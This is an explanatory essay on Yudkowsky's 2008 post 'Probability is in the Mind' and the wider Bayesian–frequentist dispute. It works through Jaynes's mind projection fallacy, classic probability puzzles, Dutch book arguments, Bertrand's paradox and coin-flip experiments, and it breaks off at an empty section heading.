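# "Probability Is in the Mind": Yudkowsky's 2008 Post and the Dispute over What Probability Is

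## The 2008 post and its source in E. T. Jaynes

"Probability is in the Mind" is a short essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a probability measures what somebody knows and does not know. If a person is unsure how a coin has landed, the uncertainty belongs to the person and not to the coin, which already has one face up. Two observers with different information can therefore give the same coin different probabilities without either having made a mistake, and neither number is the coin's real probability. Yudkowsky credits the view to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He presents it as one side of a long-running dispute between Bayesians, who hold some version of it, and frequentists, who take a probability to be a proportion in a long run of repeated trials.

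LessWrong's *Map and Territory* page dates the essay to 12 March 2008, one day after its companion piece, "Mind Projection Fallacy". Both first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of it. They belong to the Sequences, the essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote for the two sites between 2006 and 2009. According to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, an edited selection became the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015. The essay is number 193 in the book, in the part titled *Reductionism 101*.

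Yudkowsky states the thesis in terms of a map, which is an agent's beliefs about the world, and a territory, which is the world itself. The image comes from Alfred Korzybski, who read a paper on mathematics and language in New Orleans in 1931, as the website Farnam Street recounts. It separates the properties of a description from the properties of the thing described. A blank patch on a map means that nobody surveyed the area, not that the land itself is blank. Yudkowsky claims that "50 per cent" likewise records how uncertain the agent is, rather than a property of the world.

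### Three things a probability might be

Suppose someone about to toss a coin says that heads has a probability of one half. The remark may report a credence, which is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The speaker is then as confident of heads as of tails and would accept an even bet either way. A frequentist takes the remark to mean that about half the tosses in a long run come up heads. A believer in physical chance takes it to mean that the set-up itself has a certain tendency, or propensity, to produce heads on this toss, whatever anyone knows about it. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, a page on an explanatory site that Yudkowsky helped to found, sets out the same three interpretations and calls the propensity view largely discredited where the coin is deterministic. The page is partisan, and its verdict depends largely on that qualification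 about determinism.

Philosophers often classify interpretations of probability differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) groups frequencies and propensities together as two accounts of a physical concept, and divides the mental side into how confident a particular person is and how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Jaynes was much more interested in evidential support than in people's actual confidence. He called the subject "probability theory as logic" because he wanted to know what anyone with a given set of information would be justified in expecting.

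All parties to the dispute accept the standard rules of probability: probabilities are never negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that suitably scaled lengths and areas obey these rules too, so the rules alone cannot settle what a probability measures.

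The one further piece of mathematics that the argument needs is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Given that a fair die has landed on an odd number, for instance, the probability that it shows a 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Bayes's theorem follows from the definition in a line of algebra:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

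Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the credence an agent holds in H before learning E. The theorem gives the credence the agent should hold in H afterwards.

An urn holds five balls, two red and three white. Someone draws two balls blindfold, without putting the first one back, and shows an onlooker only the second, which is red. Before seeing it, the onlooker should give the first ball a 2/5 probability of being red. If the first ball was red, one of the remaining four was red, so the second had a 1/4 probability of being red; if the first was white, that probability was 2/4. Weighting these by the priors gives an overall probability of 2/5 × 1/4 + 3/5 × 2/4 = 2/5 that the second ball is red. By Bayes' theorem, the onlooker's new credence that the first ball was red is (1/4 × 2/5) / (2/5) = 1/4. It has dropped from 0.40 to 0.25, although nothing has happened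 to the first ball.

### How Jaynes came to the mind projection fallacy

Jaynes, who taught physics at Washington University in St. Louis, used an urn like this one in 1988 to expose what he thought was a very common mistake. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he describes how he came to see the mistake. As an undergraduate, he had learned the quantum statistics of identical particles from an argument that said, roughly, that because we cannot tell the particles apart, they behave differently than if we could. This bothered him because it seemed to imply that human ignorance could affect matter. A few years later, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard J. R. Oppenheimer present the same argument as a major advance in thinking, and was too intimidated to object.

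Jaynes had the same trouble with statistics. Its textbooks used terms like "gaussian random variables" and "stochastic processes" as though being gaussian or random were a property of things, like mass or length. He tried philosophy for a while and concluded that philosophers reasoned worse. Then a quiet year at St. John's College, Cambridge, started a new line of thought, and late in 1987, after about forty years of vague unease, he saw one error behind all the cases. He thought it had taken him so long because people reason clearly about a concept only when they have a settled symbol for it, and this error had no name.

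Jaynes used the name "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking a feature of one's own thinking, or one's own ignorance, for a feature of the world. He presented the idea in an opening talk at a 1988 workshop on Bayesian methods at Cambridge, published the next year as *Clearing Up Mysteries*. He gave a fuller treatment at Dartmouth College in August 1989, which was published as the 1990 paper. The term has since spread somewhat beyond statistics. *Mind Projection* (2018), an entry in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, traces it to the Cambridge talk.

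In that talk Jaynes explained the name with the example of a film projector, which turns a row of marks on a small strip of film into what the audience sees as large objects moving on a screen. He thought people are constantly tempted to project their private thoughts in the same way and mistake them for things in the world. He connected this with a distinction between two levels of statement: physical predictions, which describe the world, and inferences, which describe only what somebody knows about it. A probability belongs to the second level, and the fallacy is to read it as a statement about the world.

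The 1990 paper divides the error into two forms. In the first, people mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature. For example, a statistician adopts a gaussian bell curve to represent what is known about some measurement errors, then begins to speak of the errors themselves as gaussian, and finally devises a test to find out whether they are. In the second, people mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. They cannot find what determines an outcome, so they conclude that nothing does. Jaynes traced this second form to quantum theory and held that it was also widespread in orthodox statistics.

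A conclusion can be true even if the inference used to reach it is bad. Being unable to predict an event does not establish whether nature is determined, and someone who believes in physical chance for some other reason has not committed the fallacy. Jaynes leaves room for this belief, perhaps more than he meant to. He praises scientists for imagining what might lie behind appearances, so long as they treat the result as a working hypothesis and test it. A hypothesis of physical chance, held in that spirit, would be respectable. To exclude it, he needs the additional claim that no experiment could ever show the absence of a cause, only that nobody has found one. He makes that claim explicitly, but it concerns what evidence can show and is much more contestable than the point that the inference is fallacious.

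### Counting forward and counting backward

What Jaynes offers beyond the diagnosis is a calculation. It concerns events that turn up at a steady average rate, such as clicks on a radiation counter. Call the rate λ. He assumes that, for anyone who knows λ, the probability of a click in a very short interval dt is λ dt, and that information about clicks at other times makes no difference to it. The wording is deliberate. A conventional text would have it that clicks at one time exert no physical influence on clicks at another, whereas Jaynes speaks only of which information is relevant to which question. From these assumptions he derives the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for the probability of exactly n clicks in a time t:

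P(n) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!

The average of this distribution is λt.

An observer who knows that the rate is 2 clicks a minute expects 8 clicks in the first 4 minutes and 12 in the next 6. If only 4 arrive in the first 4 minutes, the observer should still expect 12 in the next 6, because once the rate is known, the early count is irrelevant to the later minutes.

The question can also be reversed. The rate is still 2 a minute, but this time the observer learns that 10 clicks arrived over the whole 10 minutes, and asks how many of them fell in the first 4 minutes. The expected number is 4. Given that there were 10 clicks in all, each has a probability of 0.4 of falling in the first 4 minutes, independently of the rest. The number that did so therefore follows a binomial distribution, the same one as for the number of heads in 10 tosses of a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. It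 would be wrong to reason that the expected number is 2 × 4 = 8 because the rate is known and is the only thing at work in the counter.

This answer follows from the Poisson formula. The probability of 4 clicks in the first 4 minutes, when 8 are expected, is about 0.057. The probability of 6 clicks in the remaining 6 minutes, when 12 are expected, is about 0.0255. Multiplying these and dividing by the probability of 10 clicks in 10 minutes when 20 are expected, about 0.0058, gives 0.25. The binomial distribution gives the same figure for exactly 4 clicks out of 10. The factors containing λ cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the rate. It would be astonishing for a counter with a known rate of 50 clicks a minute to register only 10 in 10 minutes, but anyone who knew this had happened should still estimate 4 clicks in the first 4 minutes.

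Ignorance of the rate therefore affects only the forward estimate. Suppose an observer knows that the rate is constant but has little idea what it is. After 4 clicks in 4 minutes, this observer would guess a rate of about 1 a minute and expect roughly 6 clicks in the next 6 minutes, while an observer who knows the rate is 2 a minute expects 12. After 10 clicks in 10 minutes, the two agree completely about how many to expect in the first 4 minutes. Jaynes challenges readers who find this hard to accept to explain how they would use the rate to improve their estimate of the early count once they know the total, which cannot be done. The backward estimate is also more accurate over many repetitions. At a rate of 2 a minute, always guessing 8 for the first 4 minutes gives a mean squared error of 8, while waiting for the ten-minute total and taking four tenths of it gives 4.8.

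Jaynes concludes that a conditional probability does not express the influence of one event on another. The total for the 10 minutes is not complete until the tenth minute, so it cannot have affected the first four. Yet learning the total changes the probabilities for those four minutes so much that the one physical quantity in the problem ceases to matter. Anyone who held to the causal reading would have to go on answering 8. The urn example shows the same thing on a smaller scale, since the second draw cannot alter the first. The published version of the 1990 paper adds everyday examples. Hearing raindrops on a window makes clouds overhead very probable, and digging up bones in Wyoming makes it very probable that dinosaurs once lived, but neither causes what it makes probable.

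Jaynes also argues that a long record of counts can fit the Poisson formula even if the events are not causally independent, contrary to what some writers had supposed. He notes that one could write a hundred computer programs that each set the time of every event by some complicated rule applied to the earlier ones, and whose output would still match the formula and show no sign of correlation. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data. A statistical test for "randomness" therefore cannot establish whether the events are strictly determined.

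As an argument against reading every conditional probability as a physical influence, this seems to me conclusive.

It is a weaker argument against physical chance itself. The rate λ is a fixed number in the problem, whether or not anybody knows it, and a believer in physical chance will say that λ is exactly the kind of thing they mean. They can also accept the backward calculation, since Bayes's theorem is arithmetic and applies to chances as readily as to credences. But they have to give up the idea that the result, 4 clicks out of 10, describes a tendency still at work in the first 4 minutes.

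Yudkowsky published *Mind Projection Fallacy* the day before his post on probability. It widened the fallacy to cover any case in which people mistake a feature of their own response for a feature of the thing they are responding to. His leading example was the old science-fiction magazine cover on which an alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness were a property like height that any creature would register. He also included arguments over the real meaning of the word "sound" and Kant's declaration that space is by its very nature flat.

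## The case that probability is a state of partial information

Yudkowsky's argument in *Probability is in the Mind* starts with a person who knows that a coin is biased, but not which side it favours or how strongly. The person flips the coin and keeps the result covered. Yudkowsky asks whether they should now give heads a probability of 0.5.

The post's frequentist denies that the probability of heads is 0.5. For this character, 0.5 would mean that the coin has an inherent propensity to land heads as often as tails, so the ratio would approach one to one over an endless run of flips. A biased coin has no such propensity, so 0.5 is the one value that must be wrong. The post's Bayesian accepts 0.5 as a description of a person's information about the coin, and argues that because this information favours neither side, anyone who has to plan should give the two outcomes equal weight. The Bayesian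 adds that theorems show that people who treat partial knowledge in certain other ways will make stupid bets.

These answers conflict less than they seem. Suppose the coin lands heads either 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, and the person has no reason to favour either. Their credence in heads on this flip is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, even though they are certain that the long-run proportion isn't one half. The post's frequentist also conflates two views, frequency and propensity. A real frequentist could reach 0.5 by counting over many biased coins instead of many flips of one coin.

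Yudkowsky next imagines an automatic coin-flipper that produces half heads and half tails over a long run. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine prepare each flip and predicts the result with 90 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky argues that neither the robot's probability of heads on the next flip nor an ordinary observer's is the real one, and that they differ because the robot has more information.

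The two sets of numbers are consistent. Before the robot announces its prediction, the observer expects it to be 90 per cent confident of heads half the time and 10 per cent confident the other half, which averages to 50 per cent. The observer should adopt the robot's figure after hearing the prediction. A commenter on the original post gave a more everyday example. An ace and three kings lie face down. One person has seen none of them, a second has seen that the first card is a king, and a third has seen that the first two are kings. They should assign probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1, respectively, to the ace being among the last two cards.

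This argument refutes the idea that a coin or a card has a single probability of its own. Someone who believes in physical chance can ascribe it to the whole set-up and still say that the robot has come closer to it. If the flip is deterministic, that chance is 0 or 1. Whether any set-up has a chance between 0 and 1 is a question about physics, as several commenters objected, and an argument about observers can't settle it.

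### Two children and four cards

Yudkowsky argues that two old puzzles are difficult because people treat probabilities as properties of objects. In one, a mathematician mentions that she has two children. If boys and girls are equally likely, there are four equally likely combinations, with the elder child listed first: boy–boy, boy–girl, girl–boy and girl–girl. An acquaintance asks whether at least one is a boy, and she says yes, which rules out girl–girl. One of the three remaining combinations is boy–boy, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. If the acquaintance had asked whether the elder child was a boy, a yes would also have ruled out girl–boy, leaving two combinations and a probability of 1/2.

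The other puzzle uses four cards, the aces and twos of spades and hearts. Someone draws two at random, which gives six equally probable hands. The last column covers a variant, described below, in which the holder picks one of their aces at random and names its suit.

| Hand | At least one ace? | Ace of spades? | Probability of naming spades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades, ace of hearts | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
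| Ace of spades, two of spades | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Ace of spades, two of hearts | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Ace of hearts, two of spades | Yes | No | 0 |
| Ace of hearts, two of hearts | Yes | No | 0 |
| Two of spades, two of hearts | No | No | No ace to name |

If the holder says yes to "at least one ace?", five hands remain and one is the pair of aces, so the probability of that pair is 1/5. If the holder says yes to "the ace of spades?", three hands remain and the probability is 1/3. By symmetry, a yes to "the ace of hearts?" also gives 1/3.

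The probability of a pair is 1/5 given at least one ace, even though it is 1/3 given the ace of spades and 1/3 given the ace of hearts. Many people object that a holder with at least one ace must have one of those two, so the probability must have been 1/3 all along. But the two cases overlap. Three hands contain the ace of spades and three contain the ace of hearts, but only five hands contain an ace, because the pair belongs to both groups. Averaging over the two cases counts the pair twice. A correct average needs groups that don't overlap, such as the three hands with the ace of spades and the two with only the ace of hearts. The pair has a probability of 1/3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so its overall probability is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/5.

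Bayes's theorem gives the same results. Before any question, the probability of a pair of aces is 1/6. The probability of a yes to "at least one ace" is 5/6, and 1/6 divided by 5/6 is 1/5. The probability of a yes to the ace of spades is only 1/2, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3. The second yes raises the probability of the pair more because it was less expected and rules out more hands.

The LessWrong post *Drawing Two Aces* describes a variation in which the holder says yes to "at least one ace?", picks one of their aces at random, and reports that it is a spade. The probability of a pair is still 1/5, although knowing that the holder has the ace of spades seems to call for 1/3. A holder with both aces would have reported a spade only half the time, so that hand gets half the weight of each of the other two hands that contain the ace of spades. As a commenter on the puzzle worked out, the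 probability is therefore 1/2 divided by 2½, or 1/5. The "either way" reasoning is sound here because the holder names exactly one suit. A report of hearts would lead to the same probability as a report of spades, so neither can move it from 1/5.

The answer to the problem about the children also depends on how the information came out. In his essay *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky recalls hearing a version in which the mathematician volunteers that at least one of her two children is a boy. If a mother of a boy and a girl is equally likely to mention either, the mixed families contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the probability of her remark. Two-boy families also contribute 1/4, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/2. The person he was talking to insisted on 1/3, arguing that nobody can know how likely she was to say one thing or the other. Yudkowsky replied that getting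 1/3 also requires assuming that a mother of a boy and a girl was certain to mention the boy.

*Updating Probabilities* (2014) treats this as a general hazard. Its best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Under the usual rules, the host must open a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. Door 2 therefore has a probability of 2/3, whereas simply crossing out door 3 would make doors 1 and 2 equally likely. Crossing out possibilities is safe only when the procedure that produced the information was equally likely to produce it in each remaining case.

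A commenter called Constant pointed out under the original post that a competent frequentist would treat the puzzles as repeated experiments and would not be confused. In 3,000 deals of the four cards, about 2,500 hands contain an ace and 500 of those are pairs of aces, a frequency of 1/5. About 1,500 hands contain the ace of spades and the same 500 are pairs, a frequency of 1/3. Yudkowsky conceded this for both puzzles but said that the real difference lay in the coin of unknown bias, where he thought frequentists offer no rational way to manage uncertainty about a single flip.

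The concession greatly weakens the argument from the puzzles. They expose the common mistake of thinking that a hand with an ace in it has a fixed probability of being a pair, whatever question was asked and however the answer came about. Frequentists don't have to make this mistake, since "hands with at least one ace" and "hands with the ace of spades" are different classes with different proportions of pairs. The puzzles therefore don't favour credences over frequencies.

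### The betting theorems

The theorems that the post's Bayesian mentions are known as Dutch book arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In these arguments, someone whose credence in heads is 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and will buy or sell at that price. If the same person also has a credence of 0.6 in tails, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person is certain to lose 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1. The person can avoid a certain loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

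*Subjective probability* (Jeffrey 2004) gives an argument of this kind for the rule that the probabilities of incompatible outcomes add. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and an agent prices A at 20 cents, B at 30 cents, and "A or B" at 60 cents. A bookmaker buys the two separate tickets from the agent for 50 cents and sells the agent the combined one for 60. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 10 cents. If the agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of such bets can make the agent lose for certain.

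The argument is about consistency more than money, since anyone can refuse to bet. The agent who loses 20 cents on the coin has valued the same certain dollar at $1.20. One commenter on the post doubted that this settles much for human beings. Nobody can work out every logical consequence of their beliefs, the commenter argued, so a cleverer opponent can always find a combination of bets that loses them money. Since everyone fails this test, failing it is a poor reason to reject any particular way of reasoning.

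A more serious limitation is that the theorems require only coherence. Suppose someone holding one ticket in a lottery of 100 million has a credence of 0.9 that it will win and 0.1 that it will lose. The two add up to 1, and if the person spreads the 0.1 over the other tickets, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit. Almost everyone would call the 0.9 absurd, but it is coherent. If probability is only a state of mind, and the mind only has to be consistent, then any number seems to be allowed.

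### The charge of arbitrariness

Yudkowsky addressed this charge four months later in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (14 July 2008). He grants that the person with the 0.9 credence is coherent and would see no reason to change. That person would consider it a terrible error to move to one in 100 million, just as everyone else would consider it a terrible error to move to 0.9. The draw can't settle which number is right either, because the ticket only wins or loses.

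A critic may want to repeat the lottery many times, so Yudkowsky switches to a question that has no repetitions, which is whether the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, then unknown, is a 4. The digit either is or isn't a 4, and no physical process will decide it. Yet it would be foolish to turn down a bet that risks $1 to win $1,000 if the digit is not 4. With a credence of 1/10 in each digit, the expected gain is 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $1, or $899.90.

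This example is a problem for the betting theorems. If the digit is a 5, then "the digit is 4" is false as a matter of arithmetic, and an agent who pays 10 cents for a ticket on it loses in every possible case. Strict coherence therefore requires a credence of 0 or 1, and nobody can know which without doing the calculation. Yudkowsky's use of probability here is sensible, but the theorems he relied on in March don't justify it.

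Yudkowsky answers the charge by separating a calculation from its subject. A pocket calculator adds 2 and 3 in its circuits, but the sum isn't about the calculator. If a fault made it display 6, the number of apples on a table would not change. Similarly, a person works out the probability of a lottery win in their head, but the calculation is about tickets and balls. Wishing isn't part of it, so wishing can't properly change the result. This is what he means by calling probability "subjectively objective".

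He also adopts Jaynes's advice to always write P(A | I) instead of P(A), where I stands for the background information. The two lottery players then agree that P(win | I₁) is one in 100 million and P(win | I₂) is 0.9, since each can check the other's arithmetic, but they still disagree about whether to buy a ticket. Asking how probable the background information is doesn't remove the I, because answering that requires another prior.

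Yudkowsky does not conclude that all priors are equally good. Some give more probability to what actually happens, and one can score them, for instance, by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. If the ticket loses, the confident player scores ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and the other player scores almost exactly 0. If it wins, their scores are about −0.1 and −18.4, respectively. But nobody knows the scores in advance, and predicting them requires a prior.

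So Yudkowsky can rule out wishing, but not the confident player. He can sincerely say that this player will almost certainly lose, but he has no argument that the player must accept. He seems content with this, since he thinks no one can reason without some prior. A commenter in the later discussion *Seq Rerun Probability is Subjectively Objective* dismissed the phrase "subjectively objective" as a rhetorical device for attaching the word "probability" to the subjective kind.

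### Bertrand's chords

According to Yudkowsky, Jaynes went further and held that a person's information at the start of a problem fixes a single correct prior. If nothing distinguishes one lottery ticket from another, each must get a probability of one in 100 million, and the player who says 0.9 either has extra information or has made a mistake. This reasoning rests on the traditional principle of indifference, under which alternatives get equal probabilities when one knows of no reason to favour any of them.

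The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a famous difficulty for the rule. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. What is the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than the triangle's side? A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through three ways of applying indifference:

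- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random. The longer chords occupy 60 of the 180 degrees available, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Half the points give a longer chord, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The inner circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

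In 1973 Jaynes argued that only 1/2 is correct. The problem doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer should not change when any of these does. Let R be the circle's radius and r the distance from its centre to the chord's midpoint. Indifference to orientation means that the probability per unit area, f, depends only on r. Indifference to size then requires

f(r) = q × r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

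for some positive constant q, which makes the probability of a longer chord (1/2)^q. The first method's distribution doesn't have this form and drops out. The second corresponds to q = 1 and the third to q = 2. To choose between them, Jaynes imagined a straight line crossing the circle and shifted the circle while the line stayed put. The distribution of midpoints remains the same only if q = 1. He also threw long straws at a circle drawn on the floor, and the chords they made fitted his prediction.

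Drory objects to the last step. A straw lands without regard to the circle, so it is clear what should stay the same when the circle is shifted. If the chords are produced in another way, the same indifference to position becomes a different mathematical condition. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers, and others, from the same three symmetries. On this account, the analysis was about straws from the start, so the straw experiment doesn't confirm an abstract analysis of random chords. Drory also describes another simple experiment whose results support a different answer.

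Jaynes's principle is still useful once the method of choosing chords is specified. The lottery is similar, because everyone knows roughly how a draw works. But a person who knows only that a chord is "random" has some information, and the symmetries do not determine a single prior from it. Averaging the three answers with equal weights gives 13/36, or about 0.36, but that only applies indifference again, to a list of methods that somebody happened to think of. Bertrand's problem therefore counts heavily against the claim that information always fixes a single correct prior, though not against the claim that it often does.

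In *Probability Theory Fundamentals 102*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Ape in the coat (2025) looks for something outside the mind that could make a probability right. The writer proposes taking all the trials about which one knows exactly as much as about the present case, and using the proportion with the outcome in question as the probability. For a coin of unknown bias, these trials are flips of all sorts of coins. Learning that the coin is biased removes the fair ones, and learning that it favours one side by two to one leaves only coins that favour heads by that ratio and coins that favour tails by it. The probability of heads stays at 1/2 throughout, because opposite biases cancel. It becomes 2/3 only when one learns that the favoured side is heads.

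The method also applies to digits of pi. The 1,253,725,569th digit is already fixed as even or odd, but about half of the digits one knows nothing about are even, so one's credence that it is even should be 1/2. Ape in the coat finds it ironic that Bayesians mock frequentists for having no probability for a coin of unknown bias, then struggle to assign one to a digit of pi. On this approach, the confident lottery player is wrong, because tickets they know equally little about win one time in 100 million.

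This is a better reply to the charge of arbitrariness than Yudkowsky's, at least where the trials exist and someone can count them. It is weaker for the coin that began the argument, because nobody has surveyed the world's biased coins to see whether their biases cancel. If most of them favoured heads, the actual proportion of heads would be above one half, and a person who didn't know this would have the wrong credence even if they reasoned correctly. If the trials are imaginary and arranged so that the biases cancel, the symmetry comes from the person's prior and not from the world.

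## The case for long-run frequencies, and what coin-flip data show

Jaynes accepted that frequencies are real properties of the world, which people measure or estimate, but he used "probability" for a number people assign to represent what they know. *Honesty in Inference*, a 2004 *American Scientist* review of his posthumous textbook, describes how he found both ideas in the remark that heads has a probability of one half. Frequentists reserve the word "probability" for long-run frequencies, and they have better reasons for this than the frequentist in Yudkowsky's post offers.

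### What frequentists want from a probability

The mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, gave probability theory the single aim of describing mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or the spread of a trait through a large population. On this view, a probability is as public as a population density, because anyone can check it by counting, and people who disagree can count more cases.

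Von Mises made the idea exact with the "collective", an idealised endless sequence of outcomes. The proportion of each outcome must approach a limit, and that limit must be the same in any endless subsequence chosen by a rule that uses only earlier outcomes. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails for ever has a limit of one half for each, but it isn't a collective, because a gambler who bets on heads only after tails will win every time. In a collective, no betting system of this kind can improve the odds.

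Von Mises's maxim was "first the collective, then the probability", and Yap (2022) still recommends it to teachers of statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Mises applied it so strictly that he thought it meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying, however much anyone knew about that person's health. He would therefore have rejected 0.5 for the biased coin because, in his view, a single flip has no probability, whereas the post's frequentist rejects it because of the coin's propensity.

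The statistician Jerzy Neyman made a more practical argument in the 1930s, when he asked how often a method leads its users into error. His confidence intervals are ranges calculated from data by a fixed rule. A 95 per cent rule produces ranges that contain the true value in about 95 per cent of uses, whatever that value is and whatever the user believes.

Bayesian methods don't automatically have this guarantee. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and 100 flips give 60 heads. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. A Bayesian who starts with a belief that the coin is fair, as strong as if they had already seen 500 heads in 1,000 flips, gets a range of about 0.48 to 0.54. Even 100 heads out of 100 would raise the top of that range only to about 0.57, so this person's range will exclude the true value, 0.60, every time they run the experiment,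 even though their credences are coherent. Drug regulators have to judge trials run by companies with strong opinions about their own products, so they have good reason to prefer Neyman's guarantee.

But the guarantee applies to the method, not to any one result. Once somebody has calculated an interval, it either contains the true value or it doesn't, and Neyman gave no probability that it does. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a particular interval is in the same position as the person with the covered coin.

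Long-run frequencies have their own difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if only actual tosses count, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, and no coin tossed an odd number of times can be fair. Defining probability as the limiting frequency in an endless sequence avoids this, but nobody has observed such a sequence, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. The limit also depends on the order of the tosses. If we rearrange an endless sequence that is half heads so that three tails come before each head, the limit falls to a quarter, although the sequence contains the same tosses. The claim that anyone can check a frequency is therefore strictly true only of finite counts, and a frequentist must assume something about how the tosses behave to get from the count to the long run.

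### Which cases to count

One commenter on *Probability is in the Mind* objected that Yudkowsky had made his frequentist repeat the wrong experiment. The commenter argued that each trial should consist of drawing a coin from a pool of biased coins and tossing it once. If the biases in the pool are symmetrical, the frequency of heads approaches 0.5, so the frequentist and the Bayesian give the same probability.

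Another commenter asked where the symmetrical pool had come from, since nobody had mentioned one. The symmetry comes from the person's own prior, as it does with the imaginary trials in Ape in the coat's method, so a con man who had brought the coin would imagine a different pool.

This rejoinder works only when the pool is imaginary. Suppose the coin came from a box of 100, of which 70 land heads 80 per cent of the time and 30 land heads 20 per cent of the time. Over many draws, the frequency of heads is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Someone who hasn't looked in the box may reasonably have a credence of 0.5, but they will lose money if they keep betting on tails at even odds. Where nobody knows anything about the pool, the first commenter thought that both frequentists and Bayesians should be allowed to say "I don't know", which is honest but not much use to someone who has to bet.

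Choosing the pool is an instance of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a frequency, and most events belong to many such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man wondering how likely he is to reach 80. He belongs to several groups, including males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames, and the proportion who reach 80 probably differs among them. Frequentism gives a proportion for each group but doesn't assign a probability to the man himself.

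Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argued in a 2007 paper that every informative account of probability has this problem, including the subjective one, although philosophers have often treated it as fatal to frequentism in particular. A Bayesian who wants their credence to fit the statistics has to decide which ones. A Bayesian who allows any coherent credence escapes the problem, but only because their theory provides no guidance. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that there is a probability of reaching 80 given that one is a male non-smoker, but no unconditional probability of reaching 80. He conceded that this leaves open which condition to use when making a decision.

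Jaynes wrote the background information into every probability, which is much the same remedy, and he also advised using everything one knows. The advice is sound, but no one else matches the professor in every respect he knows about, so there is no one else to count. In practice the professor has to judge which facts matter.

### What 350,757 flips showed

A large experiment illustrates these choices. For *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues had 48 people flip coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times. Each person flipped in runs of about 100, choosing the first starting side at random. After each flip, they caught the coin in the hand, wrote down which side was up, and began the next flip from that side. They filmed themselves, and the team audited the recordings.

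The coins came up heads 175,421 times, a proportion of 0.500. They landed on the side they had started from 178,079 times, a proportion of 0.508. If each coin had been equally likely to land on either side, both totals would probably have fallen within about 600 of 175,378, which is half the number of flips. The total for heads is 43 above that figure, and the total for the starting side is about 2,700 above it. The tendency to land on the starting side did not produce more heads overall because about half the flips began heads up.

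People differed considerably.

| Flips counted | Number of flips | Proportion landing on the starting side |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 people | 350,757 | 0.508 |
| All but the four people with the highest proportions | 338,985 | 0.506 |
| The person with the highest proportion | 2,800 | 0.601 |
| The person with the lowest proportion | 1,600 | 0.487 |

The lowest figure is compatible with no bias, since 1,600 flips leave a margin of about 0.025 either way. The highest is much too far from one half to be explained by chance. The bias also shrank as people kept flipping. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it began at about 0.515 and that about 10,000 flips might nearly remove it, perhaps because practice steadies the hand, though they couldn't rule out tiredness or boredom as the cause.

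The main weakness is that the flippers knew the hypothesis, so some may have flipped in ways that favored it. Other data also support the hypothesis, but only weakly. In an earlier set of 40,000 flips, one person's coin landed on its starting side 10,231 times in 20,000, and another's only 10,014 times. In an informal replication, 820 people made ten flips each, and their coins landed on the starting side 4,171 times. That proportion, 0.509, could easily be luck on its own.

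A physical model predicted the result in advance, which counts in its favour. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery analysed how a coin wobbles in flight. A coin that turns cleanly end over end shows each face for half the flight. Most people's thumbs also tilt the axis the coin spins about, which then swings round during the flight. The coin therefore spends slightly more time with its original face upwards, so it is slightly more likely to be caught that way. In the extreme case it spins flat like a thrown plate and never turns over. From high-speed film of 27 flips, and from coins with ribbons attached, they estimated the usual amount of wobble and predicted that about 51 per cent of flips would end on the starting side.

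### Why a deterministic coin lands heads half the time

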